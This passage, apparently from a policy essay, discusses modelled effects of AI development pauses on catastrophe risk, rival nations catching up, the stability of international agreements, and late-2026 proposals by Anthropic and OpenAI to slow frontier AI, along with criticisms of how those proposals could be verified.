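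Governments could avoid most of this by limiting companies' research after a pause. In the model, a laboratory that waits a year can repeat the original 18-month takeoff with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, leaving the rest for customers and safety research. Gan assumes that computing power keeps growing at the same rate during a pause, but companies might buy fewer chips if they couldn't use them to train better models.

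### A rival that keeps going

All of this is harder if a rival doesn't slow down. In Gan's scenario, the leader can stop completely for 12 months before a country six months behind catches up. Most of that country's early progress comes from copying the leader, and it has less to copy as it gets closer.

If both countries race, the risk of catastrophe is 80%. A one-year pause by the leader alone, with safety research continuing, reduces it to 29%, and a one-year pause by both reduces it to 27%. If both pause for two years, it falls to 7%. But these figures assume that the first country to finish takeoff can end the danger from the other. If both instead carry on until they finish takeoff, the risk after a two-year pause is 79%, almost the same as if they race. The case for pausing seems to depend more on this assumption than on the length of the pause.

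Some domestic rules do even worse. If only the leader follows them, a monthly limit on risk raises the global risk from 80% to 97%, and a rule that researchers must use older models raises it to 87%. Both rules slow the leader mainly near the end of the takeoff, when a rival with very capable and poorly controlled AI can catch up. A rule that limits capability research to 5% of computing power and reserves 25% for safety reduces the risk to 41%, because it spreads the delay over the whole takeoff and allows much more safety research.

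An agreement between the two countries would also get harder to maintain. As computing power grows, a country that cheated could catch up faster. Its catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of a joint pause to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 after two, so the other country has less time to react. With the values Gan chose for what each country stands to gain and lose, both would want to keep the agreement for about 19 months. If monitoring cost half as much, this would rise to about 32 months.

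These dates are only illustrative, but they are worrying for plans that need a long pause. The AI Futures Project's preferred plan has the United States and China pause for five years, from 2035 to 2040. For the agreement to last that long, it would probably need either monitoring that gets cheaper over time or limits on how many chips each country could build.

### What has changed since October 2026

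In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei reported that outside evaluators had begun work at Anthropic with access similar to that of employees. He also proposed five principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. The speed limit would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. He still considers stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

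Anthropic has voluntarily moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January at the earliest, while continuing smaller research projects, and is trying out a 14-day waiting period. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that the company has also moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and security work, with over 100 more to follow, and fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities.

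Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates how much delay these measures would cause, but describes the estimates as very uncertain. If companies applied a 60- to 90-day wait to every improvement from January 2027, full automation of AI research would come about two months later, and automation of nearly all office work 3.5 to 5 months later. A 14-day wait throughout takeoff would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. The six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, probably because research on better methods would continue in the meantime.

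In Gan's scenario, two months of ordinary safety research reduce later hazards by about 16%, and two or three days reduce them by less than 1%. The six-week delay could still be worthwhile because Anthropic is using it to improve security and has moved extra staff to safety. But it is a very small part of the year or two that Amodei asked for.

Lifland thinks that getting the risk low would require many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China. He wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international agreement. If the talks failed, he would want the companies to resume as slowly as they could without losing to China. His forecasts help explain the urgency, as Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that METR's report moved his median date for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second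 Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

OpenAI's leaders also published an essay on 30 November, in which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, with safeguards in place before AI passes each new level. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models in September, and said the pause had hurt it competitively. According to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, the company wants to track intelligence partly by how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that laboratories calculate this differently, which makes comparison hard. OpenAI hasn't explained what should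 happen to a company that breaks the limits.

Outsiders also have to trust the companies' own accounts of what they are doing. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or can check when training starts. Anthropic had already told investors in October about a delay of more than a month, and it released new models ten days before its shares began trading in November. The embedded evaluators could answer part of this criticism if they were free to publish what they saw.

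Companies may not be able to agree among themselves to slow down either. UA.News notes that such an agreement could count as illegal collusion, and that OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether it would be lawful. Critics suspect that the leading companies want rules that would keep out smaller rivals. Jensen Huang disagrees that the industry needs to slow down, but he runs the chipmaker Nvidia, which would sell fewer chips in a slowdown.
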